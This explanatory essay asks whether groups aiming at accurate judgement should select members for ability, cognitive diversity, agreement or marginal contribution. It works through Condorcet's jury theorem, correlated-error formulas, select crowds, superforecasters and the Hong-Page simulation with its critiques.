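# How groups that aim at true beliefs and good decisions should choose their members

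## The selection problem and the arithmetic of pooled judgement

Juries, grant committees, forecasting teams and scientific advisory panels exist to reach true beliefs or good decisions, and somebody has to choose their members. A group's accuracy depends on how good each member's judgement is and on how those judgements combine. The mathematical study of the problem goes back to 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem on majority votes. Economists, psychologists, philosophers and statisticians have since added to this work, but they have not settled whom a group should admit.

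Suppose a city keeps a panel of five to advise it on floods, and one seat is empty. Four people apply. The first is a hydrologist with the best forecasting record in the region. The second is an archivist with a weaker record, who works from three centuries of parish registers that no sitting member has opened. The third is another hydrologist, quite good, who trained with two of the sitting members, uses their model of how rain becomes river flow, and shares their goals. The fourth is an engineer with a middling record, but the last three committees she joined all did better work after she arrived.

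Ability here means how well a person does the group's kind of task alone, as measured by past results or a test. The first hydrologist clearly has the most ability. But the city's benefit from filling the seat is the newcomer's marginal contribution, which is how much better the panel does with that person than without, or than with the next candidate. Ability is one source of marginal contribution, and the other three applicants each offer a different one.

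### Estimating, searching and acting together

The best choice of members depends largely on the panel's task. The panel might estimate the probability that the river will top the levee in the next ten years, look for a better flood barrier design, or run the evacuation.

Each member of a panel gives a number or a vote, and a pooling rule, such as an average or a majority vote, combines these judgements into one. One member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate, so a person of moderate ability can be useful if her mistakes tend to differ from everyone else's.

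A group searching for a solution usually cannot average its members' proposals, since the mean of two barrier designs is usually not a design. It needs one member to find an improvement and the rest to recognise it. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, describes a model in which problem solvers take turns improving a solution until nobody can improve it further. His example has four solutions, a to d, in rising order of quality. The best solver can turn a into b and c into d, but cannot improve b. A second solver can only turn b into c, and a third can only turn a into b. Averaged over the four starting points, the second and third solvers are equally able. Yet the best solver always reaches d when paired with the second, but still gets stuck at b when paired with the third.

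In an evacuation, the members have to carry out one plan, often fast and without checking one another's reasons. A disagreement that would have improved an estimate can delay the evacuation, and a member with a different goal can do damage that averaging will not cancel. The same group may do both estimation and joint action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the example of a scientific commission, which may produce beliefs that serve as advice or take actions such as setting a budget. The three results below concern votes and estimates, so applying them to search or joint action takes further argument.

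### What members can share, and how they can differ

"Agreement" can mean three different things. Members share goals if they want the group to achieve the same thing, such as preventing drownings rather than protecting land prices. They share models if they hold the same basic assumptions about how the problem works, such as the hydrologists' account of rain and river flow. They share conclusions if they already agree on the answers to the questions the group exists to examine, as when they all think before the panel meets that the levee will hold.

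People can easily agree on one of these and disagree on another. The archivist may want to prevent drownings as much as anyone and still distrust the hydrologists' model. Two people who both trust the model can enter different rainfall figures and disagree about the levee.

A group may even need shared goals to benefit from its members' other differences. In the relay that Romaniega describes, every solver ranks the solutions by the same value function, so an improvement by one is an improvement for all. If they ranked the solutions differently, they could keep undoing one another's work. Shared models can help or hurt, because they make it easier for people to follow one another's reasoning but also make it more likely that everyone is wrong in the same direction.

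Cognitive diversity consists of differences among members in methods, knowledge, models or ways of seeing a problem. Demographic diversity consists of differences in age, sex, nationality, ethnicity and the like. Demographic differences can bring cognitive ones with them, but how far they do is an empirical matter and varies with the question. Scott Page, a University of Michigan researcher who helped popularise the mathematics of diverse groups, illustrates the link in his lecture slides with Westerners and East Asians who describe the same scene differently. An Econlib commentary on his book *The Difference* called his move from a mathematical model to racial and gender identity a sleight of hand, though it granted that he was open and cautious in making it. The formulas below contain only judgements and the differences between them, with no terms for demographic traits.

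### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet considered a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of them correct. If each member has the same probability of being right, that probability is above one half, and members are right or wrong independently of one another, then a larger group is more likely to choose correctly (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties). As the group grows, its probability of choosing correctly approaches 1.

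If three members are each independently right with probability 0.7, all three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two with probability 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five such members, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. A single expert who is right with probability 0.8 is therefore more accurate than the panel of three but less accurate than the panel of five.

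Without the assumption of equal ability, a larger group can do worse than a smaller one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that new members lower the average competence while they add to the number of votes that can outweigh an error. With three members at 0.7, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. Adding two members at 0.65 raises this to 81.0%, but adding two at 0.6 lowers it to 78.1%, even though both are better than a coin toss. The break-even point is just above 0.604. Dietrich and Spiekermann report in *Jury Theorems* that, when votes are independent, the best rule weights each vote by the voter's competence and gives a negative weight to anyone who is wrong more often than right. Weak members do no harm under that rule, but the group has to know how competent each member is.

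Independence is the harder assumption to meet. People who never speak to each other can still have seen the same evidence, learned the same methods or sat in the same overheated room, so a secret ballot does not guarantee it. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer on the security footage. Almost every juror who watches the film will get the case wrong, and adding jurors makes a wrong verdict more likely.

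They replace Condorcet's premises with weaker ones. Votes need only be independent once the shared evidence and other common causes are held fixed, and members need only be competent on more problems than they are incompetent on, in a precise sense of "more". Larger groups are then still more reliable, but their reliability has a ceiling below certainty. This ceiling is the probability that the shared evidence favours the truth, plus half the probability that it favours neither answer. If a panel's shared evidence is misleading in one case out of five and helpful in the rest, no panel of any size will be right more than 80% of the time. A panel can change that ceiling by adding a member with her own source of evidence, like the archivist, but not by adding another reader of the same file.

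### Averages of correlated judges

Averages of numerical estimates behave similarly, and the effect can be large. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes a 1924 experiment in which a researcher named Gordon had 200 people rank ten items by weight. The individual rankings had an average correlation of 0.41 with the true order, while the average of the rankings had a correlation of 0.94.

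How much a group gains in this way depends on error correlation, the degree to which two members' mistakes go in the same direction on the same questions. Suppose that n equally good judges estimate a quantity, that none of them is biased, and that each has error variance s², which is the average square of her errors. Let r be the correlation between any two judges' errors: 0 if their mistakes are unrelated, 1 if they always make the same mistake. The variance of the sum of the estimates has n terms of size s², one for each judge, and n(n − 1) terms of size rs², one for each ordered pair of judges. Dividing by n² gives the error variance of the average:

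s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

The term containing n shrinks as the panel grows, but the standalone r does not. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes this shared part as a constant loss to the group, however many experts it adds.

| Error correlation r | 3 judges | 5 judges | 10 judges | No limit on judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 47% | 36% | 28% | 20% |
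| 0.5 | 67% | 60% | 55% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 87% | 84% | 82% | 80% |

The percentages are the share of one judge's error variance that remains in the average. With r = 0.5, five judges still keep 60% of it, and adding more judges never brings it below 50%. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, cites the same result in another form from Clemen and Winkler (1985), in which n correlated judges are equivalent to n/[1 + (n − 1)r] independent ones. Five judges with r = 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent judges, and a thousand to just under two.

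Real experts' estimates do seem to be highly correlated. When thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising pages from the same five pieces of information, their forecasts had a mean correlation of 0.60. Broomell and Budescu also list studies with correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting, and infer that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile. That inference needs some caution, because these are correlations between the experts' estimates, whereas the r in the formula is the correlation between their errors. It could be a good deal lower, since two excellent forecasters will agree closely simply because both are close to the truth.

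The formula also leaves out bias. Page gives a version that adds the square of the judges' average bias, which averaging their estimates does not reduce. If the flood panel's model predicts a river level half a metre too low every spring, a fifth user of the model will make the same error.

The limit on averages also does not carry over directly to majority votes. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) works through a case in which all members cast one common vote with some probability, and otherwise vote independently. If that probability is one half and each member is right with probability 0.7, any two votes have a correlation of 0.5. Five members are right 76.8% of the time, which is worse than the lone expert's 80%. Nine members roughly match the expert, and a very large group approaches 85%. The group therefore keeps gaining from size long after the averaging formula's limit of "two independent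 judges" would suggest, but it never reaches the certainty predicted by Condorcet's theorem.

Hogarth's 1978 model applies most directly to the empty seat. As Broomell and Budescu summarise it, an additional expert is worth more if she lowers the group's average correlation than if she has the highest individual accuracy. In practice, somebody has to estimate both quantities from past records, which are often thin. A city that has seen the archivist make only six forecasts, for example, can't estimate her r with much precision. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* notes that simple methods, which treat forecasters as independent or as equally skilled, have held up well in such conditions, probably because estimates of skill and correlation add their own errors.

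### The diversity prediction theorem

The variance formula describes what to expect over many questions. For any single question, once the truth is out, there is an exact identity:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates

Suppose two forecasters predict that a river will crest at 90 and 130 centimetres above its normal level, and it crests at 100. Their average is 110, which is off by 10, so its squared error is 100. The forecasters' own squared errors are 100 and 900, which average 500. Each estimate is 20 from their mean, so the variance of the estimates is 400. The squared error of the average forecast therefore equals the forecasters' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates (100 = 500 − 400).

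The proof takes one line of algebra. Each forecaster's error is the difference between her forecast and the group average, plus the difference between the group average and the truth. When this sum is squared and averaged over the forecasters, the cross term vanishes because differences from a mean add up to zero. Romaniega points out that this is a version of Pythagoras' theorem. Page calls it the diversity prediction theorem and writes it as "Crowd Error = Average Error - Diversity". In machine learning, where researchers average the outputs of several models, it has an earlier name, the "ambiguity decomposition", and *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) traces it to a 1994 paper by Krogh and Vedelsby.

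Since a variance cannot be negative, the average estimate always does at least as well as the members do on average, and does better whenever they disagree. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) explains that averaging beats picking a member at random, in expectation, on any strictly convex measure of error, not only squared error. Strictly convex means roughly that each further step from the truth adds more to the error than the one before. But a group can beat its average member without beating every member. In the example, the group's squared error is 100, and so is that of the forecaster who said 90, so the city would have done as well by listening to her alone, had it known whom to listen to. The city also cannot improve the forecast just by recruiting people who make wilder estimates, because those estimates raise the average error along with the variance.

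The variance formula for correlated judges follows from the identity. For equally good, unbiased judges, the expected variance of the estimates is s²(1 − r)(1 − 1/n), and subtracting this from s² gives the formula. With five judges and r = 0.5, disagreement reduces the expected squared error by 0.4s², leaving the 60% in the table. For such judges, low error correlation and useful disagreement are the same thing. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) relates this to marginal contribution in teams of AI forecasting models, where a model has supplied more than its share of the disagreement if removing it leaves even the next-best team much worse off.

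### Four views of the empty seat

On the ability view, the panel should take the hydrologist with the best record, because a record of being right is the strongest evidence a candidate can offer. On the diversity view, it should take the archivist, whose mistakes are the least likely to repeat those the panel already makes. On the agreement view, it should take the second hydrologist, because people with shared goals and shared models can rely on one another's work and act on it without re-examining every premise. On the contribution view, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky anticipated in a 2009 essay on selecting groups, it should take the engineer, because the city wants a better panel and she has a history of improving panels.

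## Choosing the most able individuals

If the flood panel averages its members' forecasts, there is a strong case for giving its empty seat to the hydrologist with the best forecasting record. Suppose that the candidates are unbiased but differ in accuracy, and that every pair has the same error covariance (a measure of how far two people's errors move together). These covariances then add the same amount to the error variance of every panel of a given size, so the most accurate panel consists of the most accurate individuals. The city can therefore score candidates one at a time and choose those with the best scores.

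Ranking by past results is also practical, because anyone can compare a forecasting record with what happened. It is harder to verify that a person thinks differently or brings out the best in colleagues. A record can also be a better guide to ability than credentials. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* discusses a study in which academics, students and online workers predicted experimental results. Professors had an average error of 169 and undergraduates 187, against about 416 for random guessing. Given even a little information about how well someone forecast, it no longer mattered whether that person was an expert. Averaging the forecasts of five people also nearly removed the professors' small advantage, with an error of 115 for undergraduates and 114 for experts.

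### Select crowds

A select crowd is a small panel of the best past performers whose estimates are averaged. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2014), in *The Wisdom of Select Crowds*, tested this approach in simulations and on 90 archival data sets, and found that five knowledgeable judges gave very accurate estimates in a wide range of settings. Olsson and Loveday (2015), in *A Comparison of Small Crowd Selection Methods*, note that crowds of roughly 5 to 13 people did best in that study, which led Mannes and colleagues to suggest taking the top five as a rule of thumb.

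An unpublished earlier draft by Mannes, Soll and Larrick, *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, describes a smaller version of the test. It covers 40 sets of laboratory estimates of quantities such as distances, temperatures and prices, and about 28,000 forecasts that professional economists made of six American economic indicators between 1969 and 2009. For each question, the researchers ranked the judges by their accuracy on either the previous question or all earlier questions. They compared the top-ranked judge with the average of everyone and with small crowds of the top 2 to 10 judges. The table shows each strategy's error as a share of the average judge's error.

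| Strategy | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Top judge, ranked on latest question | 88% | 85% |
| Top judge, ranked on whole record | 75% | 90% |
| Average of everyone | 63% | 79% |
| Small crowds, ranked on latest question | 66% | 74% |
| Small crowds, ranked on whole record | 58% | 76% |

Small crowds clearly beat the top judge in all four comparisons. Their advantage over the average of everyone was much less certain. It was statistically significant only for economists ranked on their latest forecast, although some crowd sizes did better than the average across sizes. These results are strong evidence against relying on the top judge alone, and weaker evidence for leaving out less able judges.

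How many judges to include depends partly on error correlation. The draft also describes a college film committee whose five members forecast attendance with average misses of 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 people. If their errors are unbiased and normally distributed, and every pair has the same error correlation r, the average forecast has these expected misses:

| Members averaged | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
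|---|---|---|---|
| Best only | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Top 2 | 16.0 | 17.5 | 19.5 |
| Top 3 | 14.6 | 17.2 | 20.5 |
| Top 4 | 14.0 | 17.6 | 21.8 |
| All 5 | 13.8 | 18.2 | 23.3 |

When errors are unrelated, even the worst forecaster improves the average. When errors have a correlation of r = 0.2, it is best to stop at three members, and at r = 0.5, it is best to stop at two. The more alike the experts' errors are, the less a weaker member can cancel the others' errors and the more her inaccuracy worsens the average. Since real experts' judgements tend to be quite similar, this is a good argument for small panels of able people.

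Olsson and Loveday tested selection by past accuracy on American and euro-zone surveys of professional forecasters from 1999 to 2013. Their 30 trials differed in region, period, indicator and how far ahead people forecast. Small crowds chosen by accuracy over the previous four quarters had, on average, 84% of the whole crowd's mean squared error, and they beat the whole crowd in 87% of trials. When the rankings used all the available history, the average was 101%, so there was no gain. Perhaps different people forecast well in different economic climates. The small crowds usually had only two or three members, which the researchers considered too few. A method that judged forecasters by their effect on the crowd did better still.

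The benefit of choosing the most able individuals also depends on the size of the pool. In the Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, Soll reports that the ten economists who had been most accurate over the previous five quarters beat their whole panel, and that adding more forecasters made the average forecast worse. He says that choosing the most accurate people is meant for when there are 30, 40 or perhaps 100 people to ask. A city with four applicants has much less to gain from it.

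For either-or decisions, some of a select crowd's advantage may come from being small. The Santa Fe Institute reports research by Mirta Galesic and colleagues in which groups of about five to seven randomly chosen members were likely to outperform larger ones. A fair test of selection by ability on such questions would compare the top five both with five people picked at random and with the whole crowd.

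### Noisy scores

At least one member of a group usually does better than the group's average. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) reports that in data from the American survey of professional forecasters, the average only rarely beat every individual. But it is hard to know beforehand who will do best. The economist Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate member of a *Wall Street Journal* panel of about 50 in the second half of 2005, but his forecasts for the first half of 2006 ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation.

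A score reflects both ability and luck, and the people with the highest scores have usually had some of each. The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in ability. If ability and luck are independent and roughly normal, the best estimate of a person's ability is:

expected ability = group mean + reliability × (score − group mean)

Someone who scores 20 points above the mean on a test with reliability 0.5 has an expected ability only 10 points above it. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Such a person will tend to score lower on a retest even if their ability stays the same, because the first score probably overstated it.

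If all the scores are equally reliable, regression to the mean shrinks every gap by the same proportion, and the top scorer is still the best bet. The order can change when some candidates have longer records than others, because longer records are more reliable. A candidate who scores 20 points above the mean with reliability 0.5 has an expected advantage of 10 points, but one who scores 14 points above it with reliability 0.8 has an expected advantage of 11.2. A committee that compares raw scores will choose the first candidate, even though the second is the better bet.

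Noise in test scores also reduces the average ability a group loses by choosing several top scorers instead of one. Suppose 50 candidates sit a test with a standard deviation of 15 points. On average, the top scorer will be about 34 points above the mean, and the top five will average about 26 above it. If the test's reliability is 0.5, their expected abilities are about 17 and 13 points above the mean. Choosing all five therefore lowers expected average ability by about 4 points, half the gap in scores, and gives the panel five judgements to average.

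More tests measure ability more reliably. If four tests each have a reliability of 0.5 and their errors are independent, their average has a reliability of 0.8, so a person who averages 20 points above the mean has an expected ability 16 points above it. This assumes that the tests measure a stable ability, and Olsson and Loveday's result for long records gives some reason to doubt that assumption in economics.

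Without track records, people tend to rely on poor signs of expertise, such as confidence and talkativeness. In their review of earlier studies, Mannes and colleagues suggest that people can often identify the better members of a group but not its best member. This is another reason to choose several able people instead of one.

### Elite forecasting teams

The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, had its best forecasters work together instead of only averaging their forecasts. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project competed in a tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Six research teams estimated the probabilities of hundreds of geopolitical events, months to a year ahead. The project recruited thousands of volunteers, combined their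 forecasts and won.

After the first year, the project put the top 2% of its forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, in elite teams. These teams significantly outperformed all the project's other groups, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that the superforecasters maintained their accuracy for two years running instead of regressing toward the mean as expected.

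Part of this was due to selection. The tournament asked so many questions that luck was likely to even out, so a forecaster's record was a much better guide to skill than one half-year of economic forecasts. Selection was still imperfect. Tetlock and Dan Gardner's 2015 book *Superforecasting* reports a correlation of roughly 0.65 between one year's results and the next, and about 30% of superforecasters dropped out of the top 2% in a given year.

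Teamwork accounted for some of the rest. Tetlock and Gardner report that in the first year ordinary teams were on average 23% more accurate than people working alone, a comparison that did not depend on picking out the best forecasters. They also report that people who joined elite teams became about 50% more accurate in the following year. This figure is harder to interpret, because these forecasters gained able colleagues, a new status and another year's practice at the same time. But selection alone cannot explain it, since selected people who carried on as before should have regressed somewhat toward the mean.

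Members of the elite teams shared relevant news and questioned one another more than members of other groups did. According to the Association for Psychological Science, having to explain a forecast to colleagues also helped teams avoid errors. Mellers and colleagues attribute the superforecasters' success to their cognitive abilities and styles, skill at the task, motivation and enriched environment. A recruiter can look for the first three in an individual, but the project itself largely created the environment.

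*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) attributes the project's victory over other research teams to its elite teams, but also to training against cognitive biases, incentives for rigorous thinking in teams and prediction markets, and better algorithms for combining forecasts. The elite teams are good evidence that a group can concentrate its best people and get excellent work from them. Their success doesn't show how much worse the same training, incentives and algorithms would have done with less able people.

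### Average intelligence

Many groups have no record of members' results on the task itself and must use a general test. Across many studies, the correlation between members' mean IQ and group performance is about 0.28. This supports some preference for intelligent members, but differences in mean IQ account for only about 8% of the variation in group performance. If both quantities are normally distributed, then in a random pair of groups, the one with the higher mean IQ will do better about 59% of the time.

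Deliberate selection could matter more than that figure suggests, because high and low scorers partly cancel out in randomly formed groups. If individual IQs have a standard deviation of 15, the means of random groups of four have a standard deviation of 7.5. Four people who each score 15 points above average therefore make a group two standard deviations above the average group. With a correlation of 0.28, a linear forecast puts that group's performance 0.56 standard deviations above average, which is a useful gain if the relationship remains linear that far above the average.

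The correlation alone is not enough to establish how well selection by ability works in general. An IQ test measures something broader than a person's skill at a task such as forecasting floods, and their past results on that task may be a better predictor. Clever groups may also differ in education or motivation, so the correlation does not show that replacing one member with a cleverer one would improve the group. Some of the unexplained variation must be measurement error, and some may come from how members work together, which researchers on the proposed collective intelligence factor study.

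### When individual scores can pick a team

Kleinberg and Raghu (2015), in *Team Performance with Test Scores*, ask when a committee can choose a good team by scoring each candidate separately. They compare the performance of a team made up of the highest scorers with that of the best possible team. The answer depends on how the members' work combines.

If a team's output is the sum of its members' outputs, the usual test of average individual performance identifies the best team. A city that needs parish registers transcribed, for example, should hire the people who transcribe the most pages.

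Choosing people by their average performance can fail badly when only the team's best result counts, as in a design competition where the city will build one flood barrier. Suppose five steady engineers each always produce a design worth 1.01, while five erratic engineers each have a 1% chance of producing a design worth 100 and otherwise produce nothing. The steady engineers have the higher average, 1.01 against 1, but their team's best design is worth only 1.01, while the erratic team's best design is worth 4.9 on average. In the worst case, a team of k people chosen by average performance achieves only about 1/k of what the best team would.

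Kleinberg and Raghu's remedy is to score candidates on potential, meaning how good the best of k independent attempts by that person would be. With k = 5, the steady engineer scores 1.01 and the erratic one 4.9, so the test now picks the right team. They prove that the best possible team is never more than 30 times as good as the team this test picks. That guarantee is loose for anyone filling a real position, but it is interesting because the bound does not grow with team size, whereas the ordinary test's bound does.

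No test of individuals can be perfect, because the right choice depends on who else is on the team. Suppose a team has one engineer, whose design is worth 2 half the time and nothing otherwise, and is choosing a second. A steady candidate, whose design is always worth 1, raises the expected value of the team's best design to 1.5. An erratic candidate, whose design is worth 4/3 half the time and nothing otherwise, raises it only to 1.33. But if the first engineer's design is always worth 1, the steady candidate adds nothing, while the erratic one raises the expected value to 1.17. A test that scores each candidate alone ranks them the same way in both cases, so it must be wrong in one.

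The guarantee also requires the candidates' performances to be independent. Two hydrologists with the same training may have good ideas about the same problems and get stuck on the same ones, so the second adds less to the team than her score for potential suggests.

Kleinberg and Raghu prove that, for some measures of team success, no test of individuals can guarantee a team within any fixed factor of the best. One such measure is the number of distinct perspectives that members bring, a measure they connect with Hong and Page's argument for diverse problem solvers. Suppose perspectives come in blocks of four and each candidate holds three from one block. The candidates look equally good alone, but three from the same block have at most four perspectives between them, while three from different blocks have nine. For any scoring rule, there is a pool in which the top scorers all come from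 one block although a much better team is available, and the gap grows with team size.

Testing people individually can also fail when success depends on pairs who work well together. The test may select a team with no such pair, even when the pool contains a group whose members all work well with one another. Scoring people more carefully will not solve this, because individual scores leave out information about combinations of people.

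A committee that can judge combinations of candidates can also build the team one person at a time, always adding the candidate who improves it most. The ranking of the remaining candidates changes as the team fills up, because it depends on what each would add to the members already chosen. When each new member adds less to a larger team than to a smaller one, and never makes it worse, this method achieves at least 63% of the best possible performance. *Submodular Maximization using Test Scores* (2016) extends the approach based on individual scores to organisations with several teams, where each person can have different scores for different projects.

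### Too many stars

A more troubling challenge to the ability view is the claim that adding stars can make a team worse. In 2014 Roderick Swaab and colleagues reported a "too-much-talent effect" in football and basketball. Teams with more top players did better up to a point, beyond which additional top players were associated with worse results. They found no such decline in baseball. They suggested that competition for status among stars damages coordination in football and basketball because players depend on one another's moves from moment to moment, while baseball players act more separately.

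The evidence for the downturn came from fitting a curve with a squared term, which can turn down even when the data do not. Suppose a team's results improve by one point for each of its first five stars and then stay level up to the tenth. The best-fitting parabola peaks just before the eighth star and falls by about 0.4 points by the tenth. The behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn has criticised this test for reversals and proposed fitting separate lines to the low and high parts of the range.

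In 2021 Bartosz Gula and colleagues re-analysed the relationship between talent and team performance in professional basketball and found no point at which more talent did harm. Each additional star helped less than the one before, so teams have reason not to pay large premiums for the last few, but no reason to prefer a weaker player at the same price. This result does not settle the question for football, and sports records cannot rule out that rivalry harms some groups of experts.

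The status contests that Swaab and colleagues proposed as a mechanism are less likely to affect a forecasting panel. Five forecasters can each submit a number without competing as players do for the ball, and averaging the numbers gives none of them control of the answer. Status contests could matter more once the members have to agree on a single evacuation plan.

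## Choosing people who approach problems differently

When the members of a panel take turns improving a flood barrier design, the panel gets stuck only where every member gets stuck, so the archivist could help the panel more than another first-rate hydrologist. Hong and Page (2004) developed this idea in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, the best-known argument for preferring cognitive diversity to ability.

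Hong and Page imagine an organisation that tests 1,000 applicants on a hard problem and gets scores between 60% and 90%. It could hire 20 of the top scorers or 20 applicants at random. They describe conditions under which the random 20 do better, and sum up the result as "diversity trumps ability".

### The simulation

The problem in their simulation is a ring of 2,000 points. Each point stands for a possible solution and has a random value between 0 and 100, which is the quality of that solution.

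A problem solver, or agent, is a list of three different step sizes between 1 and 12, such as (1, 4, 11). This agent checks the point one place clockwise from where it stands and moves there if the value is higher. It then does the same with a step of four, then eleven, then one again, each time from its current position. It stops when none of its three steps leads to a higher value. Since the order of the steps matters, there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible agents.

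An agent's ability is the average value it reaches alone over all 2,000 starting points. In a team, agents take turns, each starting where the last one got stuck, until none of them can find an improvement. The team's score is the average value it reaches over all starting points. Hong and Page compared a team of the ten agents with the highest individual scores with a team of ten agents chosen at random.

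### A small ring by hand

A ring of eight points is enough to show how the best agents can lose. Suppose the points have these values:

| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 64 | 60 | 24 | 80 |

Each agent has two different step sizes between 1 and 3. From point 2, agent (1, 3) moves one place to point 3, which is worth 40, and then three places to point 6, which is worth 60. It then checks points 7 and 1, which are both worse, so it stops at 60. The best point on the ring is two places away, but this agent has no step of two.

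Running all six possible agents from all eight points gives these results:

| Agent | Average value reached alone | Points where it gets stuck |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 75 | 6 and 8 |
| (3, 1) | 75 | 6 and 8 |
| (2, 1) | 74 | 5 and 8 |
| (2, 3) | 73 | 7 and 8 |
| (3, 2) | 73 | 7 and 8 |
| (1, 2) | 72 | 5 and 8 |

The two top scorers, (1, 3) and (3, 1), also average 75 as a team, because neither can leave point 6. Replacing (3, 1) with (1, 2), the weakest agent, lets the team move from point 6 to point 8 and reach 80 from every starting point. Even (1, 2) and (3, 2) together always reach 80. Of the 15 possible pairs, 12 have all three step sizes between them and always reach 80, so a random pair averages about 78.7.

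### The published results

Hong and Page found the same pattern on the large ring. The figures in their table are averages over 50 trials. They measured a team's diversity as the share of positions at which two agents' lists differ, averaged over all pairs.

| Team size and largest step | Score of best agents | Score of random agents | Diversity of best agents | Diversity of random agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
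| 10 agents, steps up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 | 71% | 91% |
| 20 agents, steps up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 | 75% | 91% |
| 10 agents, steps up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 | 74% | 94% |

The random team's lead shrinks when teams have 20 members, because the top 20 agents are more varied than the top ten. It grows when steps can be as long as 20, which raises the number of possible agents to 6,840. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) reproduced the result with teams of nine on 1,000 random rings, and the random team won on 97.6% of them.

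However, the members of the random team are only slightly less able than the best agents. In one run that Hong and Page describe, the best agent scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3. The top ten averaged 87.1 individually and the random ten 85.6, a difference of 1.5 points. Working as a team, the random ten scored 1.5 points more than the top ten.

This range is narrow partly because every agent has exactly three steps. *Diversity and Democracy* (Holman, Berger and colleagues, 2018) notes that Page himself thinks people with high IQ scores probably have more tools than others. A pool where some agents had six steps and others two would be a harder test for diversity.

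### The theorem

Hong and Page also proved a theorem to explain the simulation. It makes four main assumptions:

- From any starting point, an agent ends at a solution at least as good as the one it started with, and searching again from there gains it nothing.
- No agent finds the best solution from every starting point.
- At every solution except the best, some agent in the pool can make an improvement.
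- One agent has a higher average score than all the others.

The theorem compares two teams of the same size, one drawn at random from the pool and the other made up of the top scorers among a much larger number of random draws. The same agent can come up more than once in either set of draws. With probability 1, there is a team size and a number of draws for which the random team does better.

The proof first shows that a large enough random team is almost certain to find the best solution. Let m be the probability of drawing the least likely agent in the pool. At any solution short of the best, at least one agent can make an improvement, so a random agent gets stuck there with probability at most 1 − m. The probability that k random agents all get stuck there is at most (1 − m)^k, which approaches zero as k grows.

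The rest of the proof concerns the team of top scorers. With enough draws, the best agent comes up so often that its copies fill every place on that team. The copies all get stuck at the same points, so the team does no better than one agent, which by assumption sometimes fails.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson illustrates the proof with a die whose six faces stand for six agents, with agent 1 the best. Fifty throws will include every face about 99.9% of the time, so a random team of fifty almost certainly contains all six agents. Ten thousand throws will include agent 1 about 1,700 times, so the best fifty of those throws are all copies of agent 1. The theorem then amounts to the claim that all six agents together do better than fifty copies of agent 1.

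Hong and Page acknowledge that their top scorers are exact copies of each other because of a simplifying assumption that there are finitely many solutions. In their more general version, the top scorers are similar but not necessarily identical.

### Does the theorem prove anything?

Thompson mainly objects that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. It assumes that one agent sometimes fails and that all the agents together never do, and it concludes that the whole group is better than one agent. She also denies that it applies to hiring, because nobody can choose fifty people from six applicants and because people don't behave like copies of an algorithm. Ten copies of a house-painting algorithm would paint the same wall ten times, while ten painters would probably divide the walls among themselves.

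She also found an error in the formal version of the third assumption, which requires only that at least one agent move away from each solution short of the best. If two solutions are equally good, agents can move back and forth between them, and the whole pool can fail to find the best solution. The theorem therefore also needs the assumption that no two solutions are equally good. Grim and colleagues consider this a minor correction and say that Page had already added a sufficient assumption in his 2007 book.

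A bigger problem for the theorem is that it doesn't explain the simulation. If steps can be up to 20 places long, every agent gets stuck at the second-highest point on the ring unless the highest point lies within 20 places clockwise of it. Agents get stuck this way on about 99% of random rings, so the theorem's third assumption almost never holds on them. But the simulation's results don't depend on the theorem. Grim and colleagues treat the simulation as the main evidence for Hong and Page's claim, and Thompson reproduced it too.

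### Randomness or diversity

Thompson thought randomness, not diversity, explained the random team's success, because randomised algorithms often beat the best known deterministic ones. If diversity were the cause, she argued, a team as diverse as possible should beat a random team. She built several such teams using Hong and Page's measure of diversity, and all did worse than the median of 200 random teams.

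The philosopher Daniel Singer, one of Grim's co-authors, replied in a 2019 paper. Grim and colleagues report that he found measures of diversity on which diverse teams clearly beat random ones. Hong and Page's measure compares two lists position by position, so (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) count as completely different, although they contain the same steps and get stuck at the same points. On the small ring, it gives the highest possible diversity to the two top scorers, (1, 3) and (3, 1).

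A more useful measure is coverage, the number of different steps that a team's members have between them. In the preprint *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, Grim, Singer and colleagues built teams whose members repeated one another's steps as little as possible. These teams beat random teams on every kind of ring the researchers tried. This is good evidence that having different steps does help, and that Thompson's test failed because of the measure she took from Hong and Page.

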